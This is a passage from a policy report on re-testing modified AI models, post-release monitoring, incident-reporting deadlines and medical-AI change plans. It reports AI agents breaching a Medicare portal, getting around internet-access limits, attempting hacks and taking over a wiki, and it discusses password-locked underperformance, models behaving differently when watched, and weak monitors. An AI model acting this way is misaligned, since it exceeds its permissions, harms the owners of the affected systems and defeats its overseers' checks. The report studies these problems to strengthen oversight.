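Hacker and Holweg consider three ways to decide when someone who modifies a model should take on a provider's duties. A regulator could treat every fine-tune as substantial unless thorough testing shows that the risks have stayed about the same, but this would burden small firms. It could rely on the one-third compute threshold alone, which is simple but ignores the damage a small fine-tune can do. Or it could combine the threshold with a *consequence scan*, a structured review of how the change might affect everyone concerned. They favour the combination, under which either a large amount of computation or a major new risk is normally enough to trigger the duties.

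| Change | Likely result under the combined test |
|---|---|
| Search tool for an ordinary company archive | No provider duties |
| Search tool for a nuclear regulator's files | Provider duties, if the scan finds a major risk |
| New system prompt | None, unless it asks for something like hate speech |
| Small fine-tune on well-chosen industrial data | None |
| Small fine-tune on biased data, for car insurance | Provider duties |
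| Reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings | Usually provider duties, unless tests show stable risks |
| Changing the weights to disable refusals | Provider duties |

The scan covers changes that involve no training, and it takes account of what a tool can reach. It also screens out cases where retesting the model would be useless. Hacker and Holweg describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves outdated manuals, endangering workers. A new evaluation might well compare the assistant's answers with the same outdated manuals and find nothing wrong. They would leave this case to liability law, which gives the operator a reason to choose the right documents.

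A scan can only find risks that a reviewer foresees. Qi and colleagues weakened a model's refusals with ordinary, harmless data, which most reviewers would approve. Someone looking at Betley's insecure code would have worried about insecure software, but probably not about a model whose answers favour enslaving humans. Hacker and Holweg would scan every fine-tune because they know that even small ones can have such effects, but reading the data is not enough. They also recommend running the same tests on the original and the modified model, which is a better safeguard. This also helps to establish who is responsible for a fault, provided someone has kept the original.

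They suggest replacing the present all-or-nothing choice with lighter duties. A substantial modification would require a risk evaluation proportionate to the change, while a minor one would need only an internal review and a written record. Small firms could use templates.

### How many trials does a small change take?

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts and an update raises this to 10%. An attacker who can try repeatedly now needs about half as many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs roughly

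n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

independent trials of each version. With 50 trials per version, the tester would miss the doubling more than four times out of five.

Most evaluations measure several things. With ten independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an unchanged model would set off at least one alarm 40% of the time. Cutting the rate to 0.5% for each measure keeps the overall risk near 5%, but raises the number of trials to about 730 per measure. If a trial cost $10, the average for a run in the UK institute's cyber tests, testing all ten measures would cost about $73,000 per update, even if the tester could reuse the old version's results. A large provider can afford that for a major release, but could hardly afford it for every edit to a prompt.

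### Ten small updates

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a behavioural trigger for American government agencies that use AI. Changes that move outcome measures past a threshold fixed in advance would be presumed to require extra procedure, since requiring the full process for every minor adjustment would halt deployment. Whether a change crosses the threshold depends on what the agency compares the new version with.

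Suppose the threshold is five percentage points and a provider releases ten updates, each of which raises the model's score on a hacking test by two points. If the provider compares each version with the one before, the difference is always two points, so the trigger never applies even though the score rises by 20 points in total. If it compares each version with the last one that went through a full test, the third update is six points above the baseline and triggers a new full test. The sixth and ninth updates do too, so the provider runs three full tests across the ten updates.

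The fixed baseline also makes the change easier to detect. The number of trials needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a six-point rise takes about a ninth as many trials as detecting a two-point rise. The provider has to keep the old version available, or at least its results and the exact test.

Even a fixed baseline misses changes that matter if it covers the wrong measure. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, its provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. Many clinicians disagree, because the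 explanations have become useless for talking to patients' families.

Ferrario would compare the system at two dates on everything it was supposed to do, including fairness and explanation. That is sensible, but the proposal also combines these measures into one overall level, so a gain in accuracy could hide a loss in fairness. Kaplan's overall score likewise stayed the same while individual traits changed. Separate thresholds for each measure would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

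### Staying below the threshold

A company that knows the threshold can plan to avoid crossing it. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that fell outside the definition. The paper cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, which gives AI companies a motive to do the same.

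A developer could avoid a compute trigger by distilling a large model into a small one, spreading training over many devices so that the operations are hard to count, or splitting one large fine-tune into several. Pistillo and Villalobos would prevent splitting by adding up all the fine-tuning done on a model, so that sixteen runs of 1% each would exceed their 15% threshold.

A company could use other tactics to evade a behavioural trigger, such as choosing benchmarks on which its model looks unchanged. It could also train the model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, which researchers have shown to be possible. Yew and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. A customer might steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that this wasn't a substantial modification even though the effect was the same.

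Yew and colleagues found little documentation of such behaviour under the AI Act, which was still new, so most of this is prediction. The risk is still a reason to have independent testers choose some of the questions and keep them secret, and to use several triggers together. A company that splits its fine-tuning to stay under a compute threshold would then still face the next scheduled test.

### A cheap test that prompts a full one

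Providers can't run a full assessment for every update. The European Code suggests 20 business days per assessment, so 100 updates a year would need 2,000 days of testing. Suppose that five of the 100 updates matter, and that a quick screening test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The provider would then run about 14 full assessments a year, which would take 280 days of testing, and would miss one important update every two years on average.

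These error rates are hypothetical, and the main concern is the rate of missed changes. A quick screen with a small token budget is least likely to detect a gain on long tasks. The provider could reduce this risk by including a few long tasks in the screen and running a full assessment at least every six months, regardless of the screen's results.

According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), testers doing a full assessment can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a system. But they need new evidence for claims about a model's outputs if the model has changed materially since it was tested. How much they repeat should depend on the stakes, the scope of the claim and how much they know about the change.

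Outsiders can also screen hosted models for changes. The token-probability checks of Chauvin and colleagues cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an earlier method of comparing answers and $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. They were also better at distinguishing altered models from originals. But all three methods had trouble detecting fine-tuning with adapters, which many people use. The token-probability checks also respond to new chips or serving software, and can't distinguish these from new weights.

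An alarm of this kind would therefore be a poor reason to order a full assessment. A regulator could instead ask the provider what had changed and whether it had run its own screen. Outsiders would have to test the model's behaviour themselves to check the answer, but many providers' terms of service restrict such testing. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest.

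## What can monitoring after release detect, and what does it miss?

Several of the re-testing triggers in the previous section work only if somebody notices that something has changed or gone wrong. To notice such changes and problems, providers use post-market monitoring, which is the organised collection of evidence about a model or system in use. Testers have to guess before release which tasks will matter, while monitoring draws on the tasks people actually set, in far larger numbers. However, monitoring usually finds a problem only after it has happened, and only in use that the provider can observe.

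### From an event to a decision

Monitoring can detect a harmful event only if the event leaves a trace and a person or program notices it. Someone must then confirm what happened and find the cause before the provider can sensibly re-test, restrict or withdraw the model. Which of these steps is likely to fail depends on the source of the evidence.

**Usage logs** contain prompts, answers, tool calls and timestamps. Suppose an agent compiling statistics opens files it has no permission to read. The log contains every command, but nobody will know until an analyst searches for that kind of behaviour, perhaps months later. The provider can then replay the task a few hundred times to see how often the agent does it. If the behaviour is common, the provider can remove the tool or limit the agent's network access while it retrains the model.

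**Automated classifiers** score requests and answers as they come in, so they can block an answer or suspend an account within seconds. Deciding what to do about the model itself takes longer. If the number of answered hacking requests rose after an update, the provider could restore the old version and rerun its safeguard tests on the new one. Classifiers mostly detect the kinds of harm their designers anticipated.

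**User reports** can reveal faults that nobody has defined, as they did before OpenAI rolled back its flattering GPT-4o update. The reports are often vague, so staff may need days to trace a complaint like "it got worse" to a fault they can reproduce and test for.

**Bug bounties** pay outsiders to report flaws, such as a prompt that gets past the filters. A good report includes the steps to reproduce the flaw, so the provider can confirm it quickly and try variants. If most variants also work, blocking one prompt won't be enough, and the provider may have to restrict a feature. A programme that pays only for ways around the filters will receive few reports of other flaws, such as the model flattering users.

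Outside researchers sometimes investigate without the provider's help. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of a web security service that scans pages on request. The researchers found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents using the service to get around limits on their internet access. The agents also tried to hack three public data providers. The researchers trace the activity back to at least 6 March 2026, two months before the earliest incident previously reported, and link some of it to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. Only the company that ran the agents could match the scans to its own logs and restrict the model.

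**Incident reports** come from victims, customers and journalists. The incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects cases automatically from news coverage, according to the AI Incident Database, so it will miss harm that no outlet reports. The database also lists a March 2025 privacy incident involving ChatGPT and applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales. The state agency disclosed it in October and told staff not to use unauthorised AI platforms, which made more sense than re-testing ChatGPT.

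### What must a provider monitor?

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up monitoring in proportion to the system's risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from the organisations that use it, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. For hiring software, customers might send the provider their shortlists every quarter so that the provider can compare selection rates between groups.

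Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. This could reveal problems like the one in Schnurr's hospital example, where recalibrating one system made another's alarms less reliable. But Article 72 will have no practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

The Code of Practice is already in use for the most capable general-purpose models. Measure 3.5, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to gather information on a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. A company that builds its own products on the model must monitor it inside those products. The measure gives eleven examples of methods, including user feedback, bounties, privacy-preserving logs, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of use. Companies must take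 these examples into account but don't have to use them all.

Under the Code, what a company finds through monitoring can also trigger further testing (Measure 1.2) or a full reassessment (Measure 7.6). If the risk then proves unacceptable, or can be expected to become unacceptable soon, Measure 4.2 requires the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

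Measure 3.5 also gives outsiders a way to look for problems that have not yet appeared in use. A signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market, for the risk in question
- that version's written reasoning, if it produces any
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained not to refuse.

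The company may not train on the evaluators' work without permission or retaliate against them for their findings, as long as they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The company selects the evaluators, though it must publish its selection criteria. The Code doesn't say how many evaluators are enough. Models that count as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. Researchers the company hasn't selected don't get this protection and may face terms of service that restrict benchmarking.

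### How soon must a provider report an incident?

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | In use since August 2025 |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | In use since August 2025 |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | In use since August 2025 |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | In use since August 2025 |
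| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires providers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay, a duty the Commission can now enforce. A first report under the Code describes the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of the resolution, it must send a final report that includes a root cause analysis.

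The American laws cover fewer events. In California, a critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury caused by tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of the model. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York modelled its amended law on California's.

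All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so none of them limits how long the developer may take to notice it.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that this happened during internal training and evaluation, so it was not a failure of a released product. But the case shows how long a provider can take to find an event in its own records and report it. Nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages document part of the delay.

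Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses those documents to describe what happened. The agent was researching medical spending and ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the portal. According to OpenAI, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

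| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency running the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email to its first reading | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From the first reading to confirmation of the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

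The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI may have found it slightly earlier. The agency, Services Australia, received OpenAI's email at an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

*OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government about the breach. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the company had not known about it until it reviewed its models' unexpected behaviour in August. This explains the first 54 days of the delay, but not the 29 days that followed.

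The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, so the evidence was already in OpenAI's logs. An automated check on the agent's commands might have raised an alarm the same day. In a separate incident in July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted in its report on that attack that its monitoring and alarms had been poor, and said it had since improved them.

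Some researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes archived code in which the portal itself directed visitors to an address that needed no login. In late September, neither side had released the agent's logs. The documents published in November make an innocent explanation less likely, because they describe commands run on the server and a flaw that Services Australia confirmed. The logs would still be better evidence than either side's description.

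The reporting deadlines in the table would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia sooner, because they are for reports to regulators and other public authorities, not to the owner of the system that the agent entered. If the Code's five-day limit had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report to European authorities by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Services Australia. But it is unclear whether the Code covers an internal agent that breaks into a system outside the EU. The breach was probably not a critical safety incident under California's law, because it caused no death or injury.

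Reporting deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident also favour companies that rarely search their logs, because they discover fewer incidents to report. Measure 3.5 partly corrects this by requiring companies to look for incidents, but it doesn't specify how often.

### What can outsiders check?

Providers publish some results of their monitoring. Anthropic has described patterns of use it found with Clio, a tool that summarises groups of conversations, and researchers have published an analysis of how people use ChatGPT. These studies describe what people do with chatbots, but they do not measure how many harmful requests the providers' classifiers miss.

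Disclosure of incidents is less dependable. When a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in 2026, OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. A public list of incidents may therefore omit some that the provider knows about.

Outsiders can look for traces that a model leaves on other people's systems, as Cable and colleagues did. This works for agents that browse the web, but a chatbot that gives someone dangerous instructions in a private conversation leaves no public trace. The public may never see the monitoring results in the Model Reports that companies send to the AI Office.

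### What does a clean sample prove?

Suppose a provider picks n uses at random, checks each one and finds nothing harmful. As with fine-tuning runs that all succeed, this limits how high the true rate of harmful events, p, can be. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a provider checks a million samples and finds no harmful events, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, which would mean 3,000 harmful events over a billion uses. The rate could also be zero, and the provider can't tell from the sample which is true.

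The bound assumes that the checker recognises every harmful event. If it catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(sn). With a checker that misses half, the bound allows up to 6,000 events. It allows more than 27,000 if the checker is as weak as the monitor in OpenAI's test of deliberate underperformance, which caught fewer than 11% of cases.

The samples also have to be independent. Suppose the million samples are messages from 50,000 conversations of 20 messages each, and harm tends to affect a whole conversation. The provider has then checked only 50,000 independent cases, and the bound is 6 harmful conversations in 100,000. A billion messages would make up 50 million conversations, so up to 3,000 conversations, containing 60,000 messages, could be harmful.

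Sampling is particularly bad at finding a small group of determined users. If the provider checks one request in a thousand and the group makes 200 requests, the chance that the sample includes any of the group's requests is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

Providers can avoid this problem by running a classifier on every use, but this produces false alarms. Suppose 3,000 of a billion uses are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 2,700 harmful uses and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flag in 370 is correct. If each flag takes a minute to review, people would need about 16,700 hours to review them all. A second, stricter classifier could reduce the number of flags but would miss some of the harmful uses that the first caught.

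### Obstacles that practitioners report

The American standards agency NIST studied these difficulties in 2025, drawing on 87 papers and three online workshops held that April and May (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*). The workshop participants were 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and passages from the papers into six kinds of monitoring.

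| Kind of monitoring | One obstacle |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Correct answers to compare with are often late, expensive or unavailable |
| Operations | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Usage data reveals little about what users intend |
| Security | Models may behave differently when they are being watched |
| Compliance | Many organisations don't look for breaches of their terms of service |
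| Large-scale effects | The effects of open-weight models are hard to trace |

Other obstacles affected every kind of monitoring. Participants wanted standards for what to measure and how. Some did not know what to do when they found an anomaly, so evidence can reach an organisation without leading to a decision. Developers may not know how customers use a model, customers can't see inside it, and employees sometimes use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't monitor. Companies also have little incentive to share information about incidents, and monitoring is expensive and needs skilled staff.

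Rao and colleagues worked from notes, since nobody recorded the workshops, and they didn't measure how common each obstacle is. Their literature search ended in June 2025, a year before the Medicare breach. The study is therefore a good guide to the problems practitioners recognised but provides little evidence about recent agents. Comments on how people and AI systems affect each other made up a larger share of the workshop material than of the literature, where security featured more, which suggests a gap in research.

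The participants also left open who should monitor, who should act on a finding, and what should prompt a new evaluation.

### Where a provider cannot look

The logs and classifiers described above work only on systems that the provider runs, so they don't cover downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The developer can search software repositories, malware collections and public forums, as the Code suggests, but will find only what users have published or investigators have caught.

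Some customers run models on isolated networks for security. Others use the provider's servers but have contracts that limit what the provider may store or share. Even a provider with full logs of requests and answers often can't see what the customer's software does with them. If a hospital's scheduling program misreads a model's answers and drops patients from a waiting list, the provider's records may look normal.

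Monitoring also can't measure an ability that nobody has used. A model might be released with the ability to plan a serious cyberattack, and if nobody wrote a scaffold that elicited it for a year, that year's logs would contain no sign of it. Refused requests show what people are trying to do, but someone has to test the model to find out what it could do for them. This is one reason to give independent evaluators access after release.

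A provider can't wait for the most severe harms to happen in order to estimate their rate. A bound of 3,000 events in a billion uses might be acceptable for rude answers, but it would be useless for help with a biological attack, where one success could kill many people. The provider has to look for earlier signs, such as near misses or a series of suspicious questions from one account.

Privacy rules limit how closely a provider can look for such signs. Reviewing grouped summaries protects users' privacy better than reading individual conversations, but it can miss a single dangerous conversation among harmless ones. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that even timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help a third party identify its user. Logs may also contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, so an outside researcher may be unable to check the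 provider's conclusions. More access would not always reveal what a user intended, because a toxicology student and a poisoner can ask the same question.

### What monitoring finds that tests do not

Monitoring has a large advantage over release testing in detecting failures that are rare but do occur in ordinary use. If a failure happens once in a million uses, a release test of 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of producing it. In a billion uses after release, it will happen about 1,000 times, which gives users, classifiers and analysts many chances to notice it.

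People also set tasks that testers would not think of, and agents can respond to them in unexpected ways. The Medicare agent was researching health spending, a task few testers would choose as a test of hacking. OpenAI's search of its logs, although late, found a breach that Services Australia had not reported noticing in almost three months. Searching a released agent's logs in the same way could find other harmful behaviour that its safety tests did not cover.

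Some models can recognize tests and may behave differently in them. Ordinary use contains fewer signs of testing, although a model may still infer that its provider could be monitoring it. Release tests are also too short to capture some effects on users, who may come to trust a system too much or change how they work because of it. A provider can detect these effects only by following the system's use over months.

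Monitoring can also improve the next release test. Rao and colleagues cite a proposal to compare results from before and after release. If a test estimated the rate of some failure at 1 in 1,000 and the logs then showed 1 in 100, the provider would know the test had underestimated it tenfold. It could add the conversations in which the model failed to the next version's test, with users' personal details removed.

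## What does the regulation of medical AI show about testing products that change?

Medical regulators have dealt with changing software for longer than the bodies that now oversee general-purpose AI have. Their main tool is the *predetermined change control plan*, which lets a manufacturer get certain future changes approved along with the product. British regulators have spent two years testing such plans, and ways of monitoring AI in use, on real medical products. The plans look promising for small, foreseeable updates, but in the British trials the approach quickly ran into problems when the product was built on a large language model.

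### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved medical device normally has to apply to the regulator again. This can discourage useful updates. For example, a manufacturer may not fix a skin-cancer detector that works badly for some patients because a new application takes too long.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance on change plans for AI in December 2024. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can make the changes the FDA authorised in the original application without submitting a new one. According to the summary in the Federal Register (2024), the plan describes the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assesses their likely impact. The methods should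 include acceptance criteria, which are the results a modified version must achieve before it reaches patients.

The regulator therefore approves a procedure for producing new versions and doesn't examine each version. The AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance works in a similar way. Both depend on how well the acceptance test separates good versions from bad ones, and on how many times the manufacturer may run it. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, and a manufacturer trains ten of them and releases any that passes, the chance that at least one is released is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require the manufacturer to report them all, as the recipe cards of Choi and colleagues would.

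The criteria also need to cover groups of patients separately. Suppose a detector finds 95% of cancers in every group, and an update lowers this to 75% for patients with darker skin, who account for 5% of the cancers. The overall rate falls only to 94%, so a plan that permitted a two-point overall loss would allow the update.

### A change plan for an NHS summariser

Britain's medical regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), works with manufacturers through a programme called the AI Airlock to find out how existing rules apply to their products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026. The agency chose seven products from 51 applications. It examined three in several environments and the other four only in simulation workshops, where experts discussed how the rules would apply.

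One of the three was Safe Summarisation, a tool from NHS England that uses a language model to summarise patients' records for clinicians. Its trial change plan covered changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring settings. For each type of change, the plan set out what could trigger it, what evidence it needed and who had to approve it.

The plan uses the same measures to approve changes and to monitor the tool in daily use. They include how often the tool invents facts, how well the record supports its statements, and whether it leaves out anything important. If a new version misses a threshold, the change can't go ahead. Monitoring also provides a baseline from real use, so the team doesn't have to rely entirely on a test set prepared before launch.

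Suppose the team rewords the prompt so that summaries list current medicines first. The plan covers this change, so the team can introduce the new prompt once it has passed the checks and someone has signed it off. Having the tool suggest diagnoses would change its purpose, which no change plan covers, even if the team only had to add one sentence to the prompt.

Replacing the underlying model is harder to classify. The Safe Summarisation team treated this as a minor or major change depending on whether the new model belonged to the same family and reasoned in the same way. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that most participants in a workshop on the plan were stricter, and thought even a different version of the same model would usually fall outside a plan.

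### What belongs in a plan?

The February 2026 workshop brought together people from industry, medicine, regulation and research. They tried out a draft flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant enough to need reassessment. Their views are not MHRA policy.

| Change | View at the workshop |
|---|---|
| Small refinement of a prompt | Probably fits a plan, within set performance limits |
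| New trusted documents for the model to consult | May improve the product, but needs a structured evaluation |
| New version of the underlying model | Usually outside a plan |
| Less checking by clinicians | More likely to be significant; classification unclear |
| Use on children as well as adults | Probably needs reassessment |
| Anything that raises the device's risk class | Outside a plan |

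Participants also thought that a change should be ineligible if the manufacturer can't monitor its effects. They wanted plans to include a way to track the cumulative effect of small updates and a point at which that effect requires a reassessment. This is the same problem as with the ten small updates, and the medical experts had no agreed threshold either.

A plan should also specify when and how the manufacturer will go back to an earlier version. Participants warned that returning to work without AI may be unrealistic, because hospitals change their staffing and routines once they rely on a tool. A provider of a general-purpose model faces the same difficulty when it withdraws a version that customers have built into their work.

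The type of technical change was a poor guide to its significance. DeepX AI makes a tool that helps pharmacies decide which skin lesions need further attention, and it explored whether clinicians could gradually stop confirming the tool's results. This would not change the model, but it could change the device's risk and legal class. The developer of PANProfiler, which analyses images of bowel tissue, improved the product's data and model between versions 1.0 and 1.1. In its case study, the developer found that performance had improved and that the product's purpose and risk had not changed. Current guidance doesn't make clear whether such an update is significant, so a cautious manufacturer might resubmit the whole product for a modest improvement.

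Britain had no formal rules on change plans when these trials took place. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* reports that draft regulations would introduce such rules for medical software, but only for products that an Approved Body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, already has to examine. This would exclude devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, and most diagnostic tests, including PANProfiler.

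### A safeguard that worked only in testing

One product tested in the Airlock was TORTUS, which listens to consultations and uses a language model to write clinical notes. Its developer, Tortus AI, tested two safety mechanisms in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run on real consultations. The Shell, which removes invented statements, worked well in both. The Context Guardrail is meant to stop users from manipulating the system with hostile prompts. In the virtual tests it significantly reduced *scope drift*, where the tool does things outside its intended purpose, but it had no significant effect in the shadow run.

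The results differed because the users differed, not because the model had got worse between the two tests. The virtual tests included attempts to manipulate the tool, while the clinicians were just trying to write their notes. The guardrail may still be worth having in case someone attacks the system, but the virtual result was a poor estimate of its benefit in ordinary practice.

Scope drift still happened, although nobody was trying to cause it. MHRA reports that about 39% of real-world notes contained behaviour outside the product's stated purpose without active guardrails, and 20% with them. This drop is hard to reconcile with the finding that the Context Guardrail had no significant effect, unless other guardrails produced it.

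A product's performance can also change because its patients change. Octopath, which looks for cancer in tissue images, found about 91% of cases on average, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week. The report attributes this to shifts in the patient population, though chance would also produce some variation. If a laboratory saw 100 cancers a week, the weekly figure would have a standard error of about 3 points, so it would often differ by several points between weeks even if the patient population and software stayed the same.

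Similar shifts occur between hospitals. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that a model that tested well at one hospital may do worse at another with different patients and data, and that the decline can go unnoticed for months.

The people who check an AI's work may also change how carefully they do it. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, and workshop participants expected clinicians to check such a reliable tool less carefully over time. At that precision, 1,000 statements would contain about 11 errors. If clinicians at first catch 90% of them, about one gets through. If they later catch only half, five or six get through, so the risk to patients rises fivefold even though every measurement of the software stays the same.

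The Airlock's experts suggested watching for shorter review times and fewer edits, though both could also mean the tool had improved. They also wanted to compare AI with current practice, since clinicians acknowledged they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription. Accuracy figures also leave out the severity of errors, since a misspelt street name and a misplaced decimal point in a dose each count as one error.

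These findings come from a few products, and the developers ran the case studies themselves. They are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often problems occur.

### Learner plates for medical AI

In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported on 10 September 2026. The government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares the Commission's main proposal, *staged authorisation*, to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would first operate under close supervision and tight restrictions, then receive fuller authorisation after proving safe and effective in real use.

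According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the first stage would take place with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for it. These providers would apply extra risk controls while gathering the evidence needed for full authorisation. This addresses a weakness of change plans, which require the manufacturer to foresee how its device will change. The Commission expects such foresight to become increasingly impractical as devices adapt more to their surroundings.

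It also recommended continuous monitoring after full authorisation, more regular performance reports, a public way to look up safety information about a device, and fines for manufacturers that break the rules. It said manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out in their contracts who is responsible for which risk controls, so that frontline staff don't bear all the responsibility.

On 6 October, the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out first steps for each, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Staged authorisation has not yet been shown to work in practice. On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for a third phase of the Airlock, which will focus on monitoring and on managing devices safely throughout their life, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government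 response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

Whether any of this works may depend on money and staff. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale. Harvey sees Britain, the EU and the United States all shifting towards oversight of AI in use, which he thinks will help patients only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring.

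### Purpose, outcome and operator

A medical device has a stated purpose, a known operator and, usually, a measurable outcome. General-purpose models often lack all three, which limits how much of this system their regulators can copy.

Whether a change fits a plan depends on the product's purpose. For a tool that summarises records, suggesting diagnoses is clearly a new purpose. A general-purpose model is meant to do both, as well as write software and plan holidays, so almost no new use would count as a change of purpose.

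Language models are already weakening this part of medical regulation. HTN reports that recent MHRA guidance does not class some voice tools as medical devices when they are intended only to transcribe, summarise or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The exemption depends on what the manufacturer intends, but the TORTUS trial found that a tool of this general kind often did more than its stated purpose. Numan, which sells a weight-loss programme, raised a related problem. Each of its AI features seemed low-risk, but together they led workshop participants to see a wellness product as a medical device. A series of additions to a chatbot could likewise create a risk that no single addition would.

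Doctors can often check whether a medical device's result was right. A biopsy, for example, can show whether a suspicious lesion was cancer. But even in medicine, the answer may come late or not at all. Eye2Gene, which helps identify inherited eye diseases, has few patients at each site, and genetic tests are often inconclusive. If a hospital confirmed 30 cases in a year and the tool got all of them right, its true error rate could still be close to 10%, at 95% confidence.

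A written summary has no single correct version. The Safe Summarisation team found that automated scores were useful but couldn't replace clinicians' judgement, and that having one language model grade another wasn't enough by itself. Much of what people ask a general-purpose model to do is harder to grade than a summary. A period of supervised use could show that a model often misreads prescriptions, but it would provide almost no evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

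Staged authorisation depends on known **operators** who can supervise a new version, report its faults and stop using it. A provider of a hosted model could partly copy this by starting with a few vetted customers, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Those customers would need to resemble later ones, because a trial with security professionals would reveal little about how the model responds to lonely teenagers. A provider of an open-weight model would have to complete the supervised stage before publishing the weights.

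### Could change plans work for routine model updates?

There is a good argument that providers of hosted models could use plans for changes made after release. A plan only needs to define a limited set of changes and show that the existing case for release would still hold, so it doesn't need to define everything a model is for. Providers make many such changes, to save money, shorten answers or correct small faults, and they can't run a full assessment for each one. They already control the versions, keep logs and can restore an earlier model within a day or so, which many hospitals would find harder.

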